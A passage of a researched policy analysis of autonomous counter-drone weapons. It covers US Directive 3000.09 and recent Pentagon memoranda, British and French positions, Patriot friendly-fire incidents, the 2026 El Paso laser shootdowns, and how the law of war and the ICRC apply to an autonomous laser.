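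The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to attack. The 2023 wording covers force against them, whether or not it causes damage. If the base's laser dazzles a friendly drone and the drone's camera recovers completely, the mistake clearly counts under the 2023 definition but might not have counted under the 2012 one. The change is an improvement because a weapon that often attacks the wrong thing harmlessly at low power may cause harm when it makes the same mistake at high power.

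People inside the military have misunderstood the policy too. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written shortly before the revision, describes an Army colonel responsible for developing counter-drone technology who believed the policy forbade uses of autonomy that it actually allowed and exempted from the senior review. Such confusion can keep a useful weapon more manual than the rules require. It could also lead an officer to skip a required review.

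### Criticism and the Pentagon's reasoning

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, has criticised the American policy since its first version. In 2013 it objected that the directive did not ban fully autonomous weapons and that senior officials could waive its restrictions. The 2023 version still has a waiver. Human Rights Watch also considers "appropriate levels of human judgment" too weak a standard, because officials can decide that a very low level is appropriate.

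The criticism of the standard is strongest for exempt weapons. The senior review at least requires three officials to agree that a weapon's level of human judgment is appropriate. Exempt weapons must meet the same standard, but the people who judge compliance are closer to the programme and may be under more pressure to deliver.

The Pentagon maintains that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that minimising failures cannot mean never using the weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account of the revision, reports that commanders and operators must still use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war. An official also told Garamone that AI would probably play a growing part in such systems, though not all of them would use it.

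Automatic modes on ships were justified because the missiles were fast, few harmless objects looked like them, and the surroundings were empty. The same reasons make a good case for exempting such defences from the senior review. The case is much weaker for defences against slow drones near a town, yet the directive exempts both.

It is unclear how well the ordinary process protects people when no senior review takes place. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. As of February, the division that manages education on the principles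 had filled three of its ten posts.

The sample is small and includes surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous weapon that uses AI, including exempt ones, to be consistent with the responsible-AI strategy. If project teams cannot get advice on the principles, an exemption removes one of the few occasions when someone outside the team would check whether the weapon follows them.

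### British and French policy

Britain and France have each published a position on autonomy, but both positions are closer to statements of principle than to procedures for reviewing a particular weapon.

The British defence ministry said in 2022 that AI-enabled weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". That can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The British position makes no exception for less forceful weapons, so it would apply to both a laser and a missile if they used AI to choose targets. It might not cover an older automatic gun with no AI. The American directive does cover such a gun, because its definition depends on what a weapon does rather than the technology inside it.

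France distinguishes between fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it has said it will not use, and lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, which its defence ethics committee considered acceptable in 2021 if they remained under human command. Both categories cover only lethal weapons, so a microwave weapon that could only disrupt a drone's electronics might fall outside them before anyone considers how it is supervised. As with the American exemption, this works only if a military judges lethality by the effects on everyone the beam can reach, and it may be tempted to consider only the target.

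### The overdue revision

American policy may already be moving towards more autonomy. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, without announcing it, has a new chapter on the future. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever automated tools they use.

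The doctrine describes how the armed forces choose targets and what they may need later, but Directive 3000.09 still determines which weapons need approval now. An officer could not cite the doctrine's chapter on the future as permission to let the base's laser fire without supervision. The doctrine may still affect which weapons the services request. Outsiders cannot examine it properly because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

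The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, but as of 4 December 2026 no revision appears to be public. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new version is published, the 2023 rules are the best available guide.

In the memorandum, the White House says it wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so a revision could include fewer senior reviews or broader exemptions. The White House also wants AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it ordered standard test methods for national-security AI within 120 days. Better tests could make a shorter review less risky if they came first.

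Its definition of controllability requires the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action "as needed". The current definition of operator supervision, in the 2023 directive, is stricter because the operator must be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. Suppose the microwave weapon brings down eight friendly drones, and the operator sees them fall and switches it off. The operator has monitored the outcome and taken corrective action, but may have acted too late to count as a supervisor under the directive. If a revision replaced the definition of supervision with that of controllability, more weapons would qualify for the exemptions without becoming any safer.

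The rules will also need to cover the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for the command in September, with the aim of speeding up the adoption of uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, with powers like those of an armed service. The 2023 directive makes the existing services, US Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. Other combatant commands' duties mainly concern how they use weapons. If the new command can develop and buy its own weapons, the revision should make it responsible for submitting them too.

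The Pentagon is under particular pressure to buy and field counter-drone weapons faster. Hegseth's recent guidance aims to shorten the approval process for doing so, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Faster purchasing does not by itself change who must approve an autonomous mode, but it leaves less time to establish whether an operator can stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable.

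## How tolerance for error is set and revised

The American definition of operator supervision depends on how much damage is acceptable. For the base's laser, political leaders, approval offices and commanders each decide part of this limit. They also revise it, usually after an accident but sometimes after a success or a complaint about delay.

### Who accepts the risk

Political leaders set the outer limits. Congress has specified by law which domestic military sites the armed forces may defend against drones, and the president and the defence secretary control the rules on what forces may shoot at. Approval offices judge the equipment, including whether the laser is safe to operate and lawful as a weapon, and which radio frequencies its radar may use. The base commander decides whether to switch on an approved laser on a particular night, and in which mode.

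Commanders and the officials who approve weapons answer for different mistakes. If a newly approved laser blinds a pilot, investigators will ask who approved it. If a drone hits a hangar while the laser is still awaiting approval, they are more likely to question the commander, who had no control over the delay. An approval office therefore has a reason to be more cautious than the commander would like.

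Tolerance also depends on what the weapon is for. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defence for 35 years, gives an example in *Patriot Wars*. The Patriot missile system took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley writes that "risk tolerance is very high" in a nuclear war, so it made sense to let Safeguard's computer run the battle once somebody had given the order to start. The Army adopted the same way of firing for Patriot, although the level of risk was different because Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistaken identity is far more likely.

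### The same laser in combat and over a home city

The setting matters a lot, even when the laser, the operator and the harm from each mistake are the same. Suppose the base's software flags 22 objects in a war zone, of which 20 are hostile drones and two are hobby drones, as in the earlier raid. At home it also flags 22 objects, but only two are hostile.

| Setting | Hostile objects among 22 | Loss if the laser fires at all of them | Loss with a human check | Loss if it holds fire |
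|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 20 | 210 | 312 | 2,000 |
| Home | 2 | 1,110 | 249 | 200 |

The base does best to fire without an operator's check in combat and to hold fire at home, because even an operator who catches 80% of the false alarms there would let the laser shoot down four harmless drones. Holding fire at home does even less harm if the hostile drones are only taking pictures. A nearby airport strengthens the case for restraint, since a mistake could endanger a crewed aircraft.

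In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced about ten older memoranda with a single policy that gives commanders in the United States more freedom, including discretion to act against "all manner of" drone threats, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the armed services kept different lists of the sites the law covered. A commander whose base appeared on only one list could reasonably have wondered whether the law allowed any shot at a drone, whether a person or an automated system fired it.

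### Counting delay as a risk

Matt Ross, director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, said that people often talk about the risk of action but that he wanted to think about "the risk of inaction" (U.S. Army, *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*). Hegseth built this idea into the approval process with a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, which requires offices that review counter-drone requests to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

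ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes the main changes. An office that rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an office doesn't answer within 30 days, whoever made the request must notify the secretary's front office. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

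Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent, who saw it, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrections concern lawyers' roles. The earlier version gave a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes a role in legal support and in coordinating a fielding review. The corrected copy removes both references, and completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The deletion does not show that Hegseth abolished the fielding review.

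Delaying the laser's deployment causes losses that the base can estimate. Suppose the base has no other defence, and a hostile drone that would do 100 units of damage arrives every 20 days. If the laser would stop each drone but cause 5 units of harm in side effects, a 60-day delay leaves the base 285 units worse off. More testing during those 60 days is worthwhile only if it prevents a greater expected loss. If the feared mistake is shooting down a crewed aircraft, a loss of 2,000 units, the testing has to cut the chance that the laser ever does so by about 14 percentage points. If the drones only take pictures and do 10 units of damage each, the delay leaves the base 15 units worse off, and a cut of less than one point is enough.

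This comparison works only if both sides are written down. A signed refusal helps because someone else can check whether the reasons are good. But the published descriptions of the memorandum don't mention a matching requirement for an office to record the risk it accepts when it quickly approves a request. If reviewers have to justify only their refusals, some will approve doubtful requests to avoid the paperwork.

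The part on interim approval bears most directly on tolerance for error. When tests indicate "low or manageable risk", offices are to issue temporary or conditional approvals so that operators can use a system while the longer paperwork continues. The Pentagon's safety standard grades risks as high, serious, medium or low but doesn't define "manageable" as a grade, so an official could apply the word to a serious risk that operators control by following a procedure. An interim approval for the base would be safer if it limited the system to daylight and one sector of sky and required a human check before every shot.

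When commanders face the same threat, Hegseth also wants offices to reuse test results and safety measures that another service or agency has already accepted. This avoids pointless repetition, but the same threat can appear in very different surroundings. A test in an empty desert can show how quickly a laser burns through a quadcopter, but it is much less useful for judging the risk to a town behind the quadcopter. Moving the laser to that town should therefore count as a material change.

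The department said the memorandum does not modify the rules on operational use, and the published accounts mention no authorisation for a weapon to fire autonomously. Hegseth also says delivering a system is a success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely, a statement that a cautious commander could cite.

His broader message still favours boldness. Harper reported for DefenseScoop that, in a 2025 memorandum on American drones, he called for "risk-taking" and told senior officers to set the tone. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, is examining how far the services have followed the task force's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems.

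### What officers and cadets accept

Formal approval does not guarantee that officers will trust a weapon. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) describes an October 2023 experiment that tested what affects this trust. The participants were senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable responses, according to his earlier summary, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

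Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and effect on civilians. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because he varied the features independently, he could estimate how much each one changed the average rating.

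| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The highest level of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

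Both precision and civilian harm mattered, but civilian harm had by far the largest effect, about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. But the comparison depends partly on the levels Lushenko chose. Casualties ranged from almost none to more than a thousand, while precision ranged only from moderate to maximum. A base choosing between a gun and a laser for drone defence would rarely face such a large difference in civilian deaths.

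In this experiment, Lushenko explains high precision as a low rate of false positives, or misidentified targets. A laser that hits within a centimetre of the chosen spot on the wrong drone would score badly. The result therefore supports better identification, but gives no reason to think that officers would trust a weapon more because it aims well.

Officers' average trust was 0.59 for full autonomy and 0.68 for shared control, both above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted "above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. The raid in which 20 of the 22 flagged objects (91%) are hostile drones would not meet that standard.

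The experiment measured officers' trust, not their decisions to fire. Its scenarios also told them how many civilians would die, which a commander can only estimate. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions as well as battlefield weapons, but the opening scenario is about technology that an army uses in war, which makes the study more relevant to the base than its title suggests. However, the study used a convenience sample of one country's senior officers, and none of the nine features distinguished beam weapons from guns.

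In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Lushenko links the difference to generation. Inexperience could explain it equally well, because few cadets have had to answer for a mistaken attack. Either way, the people who will soon operate such weapons may accept more false alarms than their commanders would.

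Members of the public also care about mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons more error-prone than human-operated systems. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a later experiment in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to information about targeting risks. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

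### How success made Patriot crews too trusting

When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode because early studies had shown that the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the war left the Army complacent, and it then reduced its crews' experience and training.

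He had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. The problem he described is automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin have since tested for it among cadets at the US Military Academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). A run of successes encourages automation bias, because an operator who has never seen the system make a mistake has little reason to look for one.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and launched in self-defence. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004), the source of this account, lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation"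 among the causes. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

The crew did check the aircraft before firing by sending it an electronic "friend or foe" query. It did not reply, probably because a power failure had disabled its transponder without warning the pilot. But the computer had already used the missing reply in its classification, so the crew's check repeated the machine's mistake. An operator at the base might do the same by confirming a hostile symbol for a friendly drone with a broken radio.

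The Tornado might have survived if the crew had seen the wider picture of friendly flights, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A narrower rule based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado. The British inquiry also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

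US Central Command put more weight on the failed transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the rules were part of the problem, because they allowed so much error that a crew could follow them and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### When an extra human step failed

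After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode. No missile could then leave until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In early April, radar interference caused a Patriot system to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. Hawley thinks the missile then searched for the target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and destroyed it. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

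A person had acted before the launch, but nobody had knowingly confirmed an attack. The standby arrangement would have been a human check only if the officer had understood that "ready" meant "fire". At the base, a single switch that both warms up the laser and allows it to engage targets would risk the same mistake.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had taught them. The Army had trained them to over-rely on the machine, which the term "automation bias" can obscure by making the failure sound like a weakness of individual operators.

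*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on software development and procurement. Besides the Patriot deaths, it examines the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655, software upgrades during the 2021 Kabul airlift, and the 2017 collision of USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew for that collision, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The paper's explanation is compatible with that of Hawley, who also criticises the military for fixing detailed requirements at the start of a programme, before users have discovered how the automation behaves.

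### What the Army and Air Force changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to the second accident by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring them to get its permission for each shot. There is often too little time to do that against a ballistic missile, so the decision largely removed Patriot from combat. No further ballistic missiles needed to be shot down, and Patriot did not fire again during that campaign.

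Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents among 11 engagements, or 18%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The Air Force could not have known Patriot's long-run error rate from that record, but it did not need a precise figure to decide that losing another friendly aircraft was a worse risk than letting a missile through. If Iraq had fired more missiles, the same decision might have led to more deaths than it prevented. In that case, a record of the "risk of inaction" would have been useful.

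The Army later added oversight to the firing process and began teaching crews that the system can be wrong. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classification. In 2017, Hawley thought these changes were incomplete. The Army had not substantially lengthened the training, crews still moved on before becoming truly proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software. The Air Force had kept its authority over Patriot shots. Restricting the weapon had proved easier than building the expertise that might have justified relaxing the restriction.

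The British inquiry called for closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations. The commander who reviewed it also wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit to show a warning for every kind of transponder failure. These measures reduce errors at the source, regardless of which weapon is on the ground.

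Hawley thinks a large missile attack can require automatic fire, and that operators who intervene too often can also make a defence fail. His conditions for automatic fire are that users accept that the system is fallible, build trust from experience in particular situations, and practise on difficult cases. For the base's laser, a year of shooting down target drones would give its users little reason to trust it to recognise a friendly one.

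### Two laser shots near El Paso

In February 2026, laser shots at two objects near El Paso, Texas, led the FAA to close airspace. Press reports differ on some details, and much of their information about the first shot comes from unnamed officials.

| | Early February, near Fort Bliss | Late February, near Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired | Customs and Border Protection, in most reports | The US military, according to members of Congress |
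| Who authorised it | The Pentagon let the agency use the laser, according to an unnamed official | Not publicly established |
| What it hit | Reportedly a Mylar balloon, though one later report says it hit no target | A Customs and Border Protection drone |
| FAA response | Ten-day closure over El Paso, lifted within hours | Closure around Fort Hancock |

The best evidence on who authorised the first shot is a US official's statement to NPR (2026) that the Pentagon had permitted Customs and Border Protection to use the laser against what the agency took to be a drug cartel's drone. In ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026), two sources said that the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent, had used the laser, and one said that the object was a balloon. The War Zone's *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use a Glaring Example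 of Drone Defense* also describes border personnel firing at a supposed cartel drone.

Sources told DW that the Army had gone ahead without FAA approval, although the two had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February. Their account need not contradict the other reports, since the military could have supplied and authorised the laser while border personnel fired it. The balloon story is less certain, because the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the earlier shot "did not hit a target". That may mean only that it hit no drone, or the balloon story may be wrong.

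In the second incident, members of Congress said on 26 February that the military had shot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection. The Associated Press reported that it was not clear why the military had used the laser. Without knowing who gave the order or what they could see, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was a bad display, a missing flight notice or a hasty judgement.

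On the public evidence, the El Paso incidents were failures of identification and coordination, not of autonomous firing. None of these reports describes a laser choosing a target or firing by itself. In the first incident, they describe people who thought they saw a hostile drone. The automated checks that AeroVironment describes for its LOCUST laser might not catch such a mistake, because a balloon could pass all of them.

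The two shots are equally poor evidence that human checks work. They were the only ones publicly reported in the area in that fortnight, and if the balloon reports are right, both hit something harmless. Two cases are too few to establish an error rate, and successful shots may have gone unreported. But these two show that a person firing a weapon can make the kind of mistake a human check is meant to prevent, even when the weapon scatters no shells.

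The balloon itself was worth almost nothing. If balloons were the only possible mistake and a hostile drone would do 100 units of damage, the base's laser, with side effects of 5 units, could fire whenever the chance of a hostile drone exceeded 5%. But if each shot not coordinated with the aviation regulator also closed the local airport, adding 200 units of harm, the side effects would rise to 205 and the shot would not be worth taking even if the drone were certainly hostile. A prior agreement with the regulator could then reduce the total harm far more than replacing the gun with the laser did.

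After the Patriot deaths, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire, but after these errors the Pentagon and the FAA tested the laser together and then agreed on precautions for its use. One likely reason for the difference is that nobody died near El Paso. Another is that the main dispute was about danger to air traffic, which can be tested at a range, although such a test cannot show whether soldiers will recognise a border agency's drone.

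Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, called for an independent investigation after the two incidents. The investigation would need to establish who authorised the second shot, what the operators saw, and whether anyone had asked the border agency about its flights. If the operators had no way to ask, a shared flight list and a telephone number would address the cause more directly than a new restriction on the laser.

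## What the law of war requires when side effects are small

A list of civilian and friendly flights would also help in wartime, because the law of war requires attackers to check what they are about to hit. That law applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime, domestic law and human rights law determine whether a base may shoot at a drone. Suppose the base is in a war zone and its laser can select and fire at drones by itself.

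The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Countries outside the treaty must still follow customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, keeps a list of customary rules. The table follows the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which matches the treaty's articles to the rules on that list.

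| Rule | What it requires | Articles | Does it bind non-parties as custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | Yes |
| Doubt about objects | Presume that an object is civilian if it normally serves civilian purposes | 52(3) | Custom requires a careful assessment of the evidence; the presumption is in the treaty |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | 51(5)(b), 57 | Yes |
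| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57 | Yes |

Governments dispute details of the ICRC's list, but few deny the three basic principles.

The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so burning an incoming drone counts as an attack. Dazzling its camera for a few seconds might not count as violence, in which case most of these rules would not apply. The base would still have to take constant care to spare civilians, because that duty covers all military operations.

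### Applying the rules to the laser

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An armed enemy drone heading for the runway meets both conditions, and a hobbyist's quadcopter meets neither. The base's own drone is not a civilian object, so shooting it down by mistake is costly but does not break the rule of distinction.

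The law of war can forbid shots that the base's calculation allows. Because the laser put only hobby drones at risk, its firing threshold fell to a 0.37 chance that the object was hostile. The law sets no percentage, but a commander who knowingly fires at objects that are probably civilian can hardly claim to be attacking only military objectives, even if those objects are cheap quadcopters. The commander can reasonably cite an object's flight toward a runway in wartime if that behaviour makes it more likely to be hostile, but not if it only makes a mistake more frightening.

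Small side effects make it easier for an attack to meet the proportionality rule. A laser shot over empty fields at a drone that could destroy a hangar passes easily, while a burst from the gun towards the village may not. The commander has to count all foreseeable civilian harm, including indirect harm such as a patient's death after a microwave pulse stops an infusion pump. The test applies to each attack separately, so it may never account for the harm that builds up when a weapon with smaller side effects fires more often.

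In the ICRC's view, a commander may judge the military advantage of related strikes in light of the whole attack, but must judge unrelated strikes individually. Shots at twenty drones in one raid could reasonably be judged together, but shots at twenty stray drones over a week probably could not.

The law requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A ten-second human check is clearly feasible when a single drone is 100 seconds away, but it may not be for the last drones in a large raid. The duty to call off an unlawful attack is easier to meet with a laser, whose beam can be shut off, than with a microwave weapon, whose pulse cannot be recalled.

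These duties fall on people, and once an autonomous weapon is active nobody chooses its individual targets. The ICRC therefore says the assessment must happen before activation. Whoever switches on the laser must be satisfied that every shot it might take would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that starts at activation, though it acknowledges that others place the start of an attack at a different point.

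### The case for letting the laser act alone

If the gun and the laser would both stop a drone, and the gun's shells might hit the village, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the laser. Supporters of autonomy can use the same duty to argue that a human check meant to protect civilians could endanger them. In the earlier raid, waiting for one person to check each target let five more drones past the laser. At the fuze failure rate assumed earlier, seven or eight live shells might land outside the base if the gun had to fire at each of those drones.

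But a laser with a human check is also a means of attack, and the law requires commanders to compare all the means available. The ICRC argues that the rules may require a commander to use a weapon that allows human intervention if doing so is feasible and reduces civilian harm. In the raid, adding a second person to check targets removed the entire delay. The duty to take precautions therefore favours autonomy only when the base runs out of time or people, and a commander who could have found a second checker beforehand has a weak excuse for not having one.

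Another argument is that a laser restricted to drones requires few value judgements. A weapon that attacks people must recognise surrender and injury. According to the ICRC, a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor. A drone has no crew to surrender or be wounded. If the laser can fire only at small drones over empty land, the commander can assess proportionality in advance. The machine then only has to determine whether an object is a hostile drone, which is a question of fact.

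This argument is convincing for proportionality, but it shows only that the question of distinction has a correct answer. Finding that answer may require a flight plan that the laser's computer has never received.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a useful precedent for supporters of autonomous lasers. To avoid "indiscriminate area effects", it bans most weapons that scatter small explosives but allows some that contain fewer than ten. Each of those explosives must detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself. The drafters accepted some automatic targeting in weapons that do less damage to their surroundings. Because they also limited the number of munitions and the type of target, the precedent supports an autonomous laser with strict limits much better than one without them.

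### Objections to relying on small side effects

Civilian and military drones often look alike, and one side's drones may look like the other's. The same model of quadcopter can film a wedding or drop a grenade. The best reply to this objection is that a person looking at the same camera picture cannot tell them apart either. The base can also close the airspace, or limit autonomous fire to large attack drones with a distinctive shape and speed. This largely answers the objection for large attack drones, but the objection still holds for quadcopters where a person can find out something the machine cannot, for instance by calling an aid agency that flies medicine to a clinic.

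Expected harm also depends on the surroundings. Suppose the wreckage of a drone endangers ten square metres of ground. If it falls on farmland where 20 people are working in a square kilometre, the expected number of people hit is 0.0002. If it falls on a market with 2,000 people in two hectares, the expected number is one, which is 5,000 times higher. These figures are invented, but they show how an assessment that is sound on an ordinary day can be badly wrong on a market day, even if the laser and its software haven't changed.

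A commander can respond by authorising the laser for 20 minutes at a time and programming it to hold fire when the wreckage would land on a marked area. These limits work for markets that keep to a timetable but not for a column of refugees on a road that the map shows as empty, so somebody has to watch for such changes and have the authority to switch the laser off. Short authorisations also require more staff, which reduces the benefit of automation.

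The objection about precedent concerns what could happen beyond this base. Once officials accept that a laser can fire unchecked because it harms few bystanders, they may connect the same software to the gun, or point a similar weapon at people. The ICRC already sees militaries using autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations, and warns that this could erode existing limits.

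A good reply is that the harsher weapons came first. Ships had automatic guns decades before they had useful lasers, and the US exemptions from senior review are mostly not based on how much harm a weapon does to its surroundings. The law has also kept some distinctions between weapons. The 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ban on blinding lasers did not stop the development of lasers to use against equipment.

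The history of landmines is less reassuring about how soon states will act. They agreed on restrictions in 1980, tightened them in 1996 and agreed on the ban a year later, after mines had already killed and injured many civilians. The objection still matters, mainly as a warning about how to word a permission. A permission to engage drones of a certain size, in one sector, for 20 minutes, is much harder to interpret broadly than one based on "low collateral effects", which the maker of a precise missile could also claim.

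### The Red Cross position

The ICRC has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It says weapons that use machine learning are likely to fall into the second group, especially if they keep learning after activation. A drone-recognition network that stops learning before it is used should be easier to justify, but its users would still need to know how it behaves in the conditions at the base.

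The ICRC proposes limits on how militaries use other autonomous weapons. Its 2025 paper does not discuss drones as targets, so the right-hand column of the table is an interpretation.

| Proposed limit | How the base's laser fits |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships | A purpose-built attack drone fits. A shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade is probably military only because of its current use |
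| Limited duration | A 20-minute authorisation fits better than a week-long one |
| Limited area | One sector fits, if the assessment includes where the beam and wreckage go |
| Limited number of engagements | A forced pause after five shots fits. Unlimited firing does not |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Closed airspace over empty land fits. A base next to a town does not |
| Effective supervision and timely intervention, as far as feasible | The laser fits if the operator can stop it before it does the damage |

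When supervision is not feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. An automatic shut-off could serve the same purpose for the laser.

According to the ICRC, militaries already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way. They generally aim them at military objects, keep most of them away from civilians, and have an operator supervise almost all of them in real time. The automatic guns on ships fit this description well, but drone defence on land fits it less well because a hobbyist's quadcopter is a civilian object. Airspace with hobby quadcopters in it therefore fails the condition about civilian objects, even if nobody is below. In the base's calculation, by contrast, autonomy looked best when hobby drones were the only thing the laser could hit by mistake.

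Defenders could object that limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would leave the base exposed to cheap, improvised drones, which may come in large numbers. A person could still order the laser to fire at them, but this may be too slow in a large raid. The ICRC still has a strong reason for the limit, because an object's use can change between activation and firing, as when a requisitioned bus goes back to carrying civilians. A quadcopter can change hands just as quickly, although if it is already diving at a hangar, there is little doubt that it is being used to attack.

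### The ban on blinding lasers

A separate rule applies to lasers regardless of their autonomy. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1995, prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. The ICRC also considers the ban on using these weapons to be customary law.

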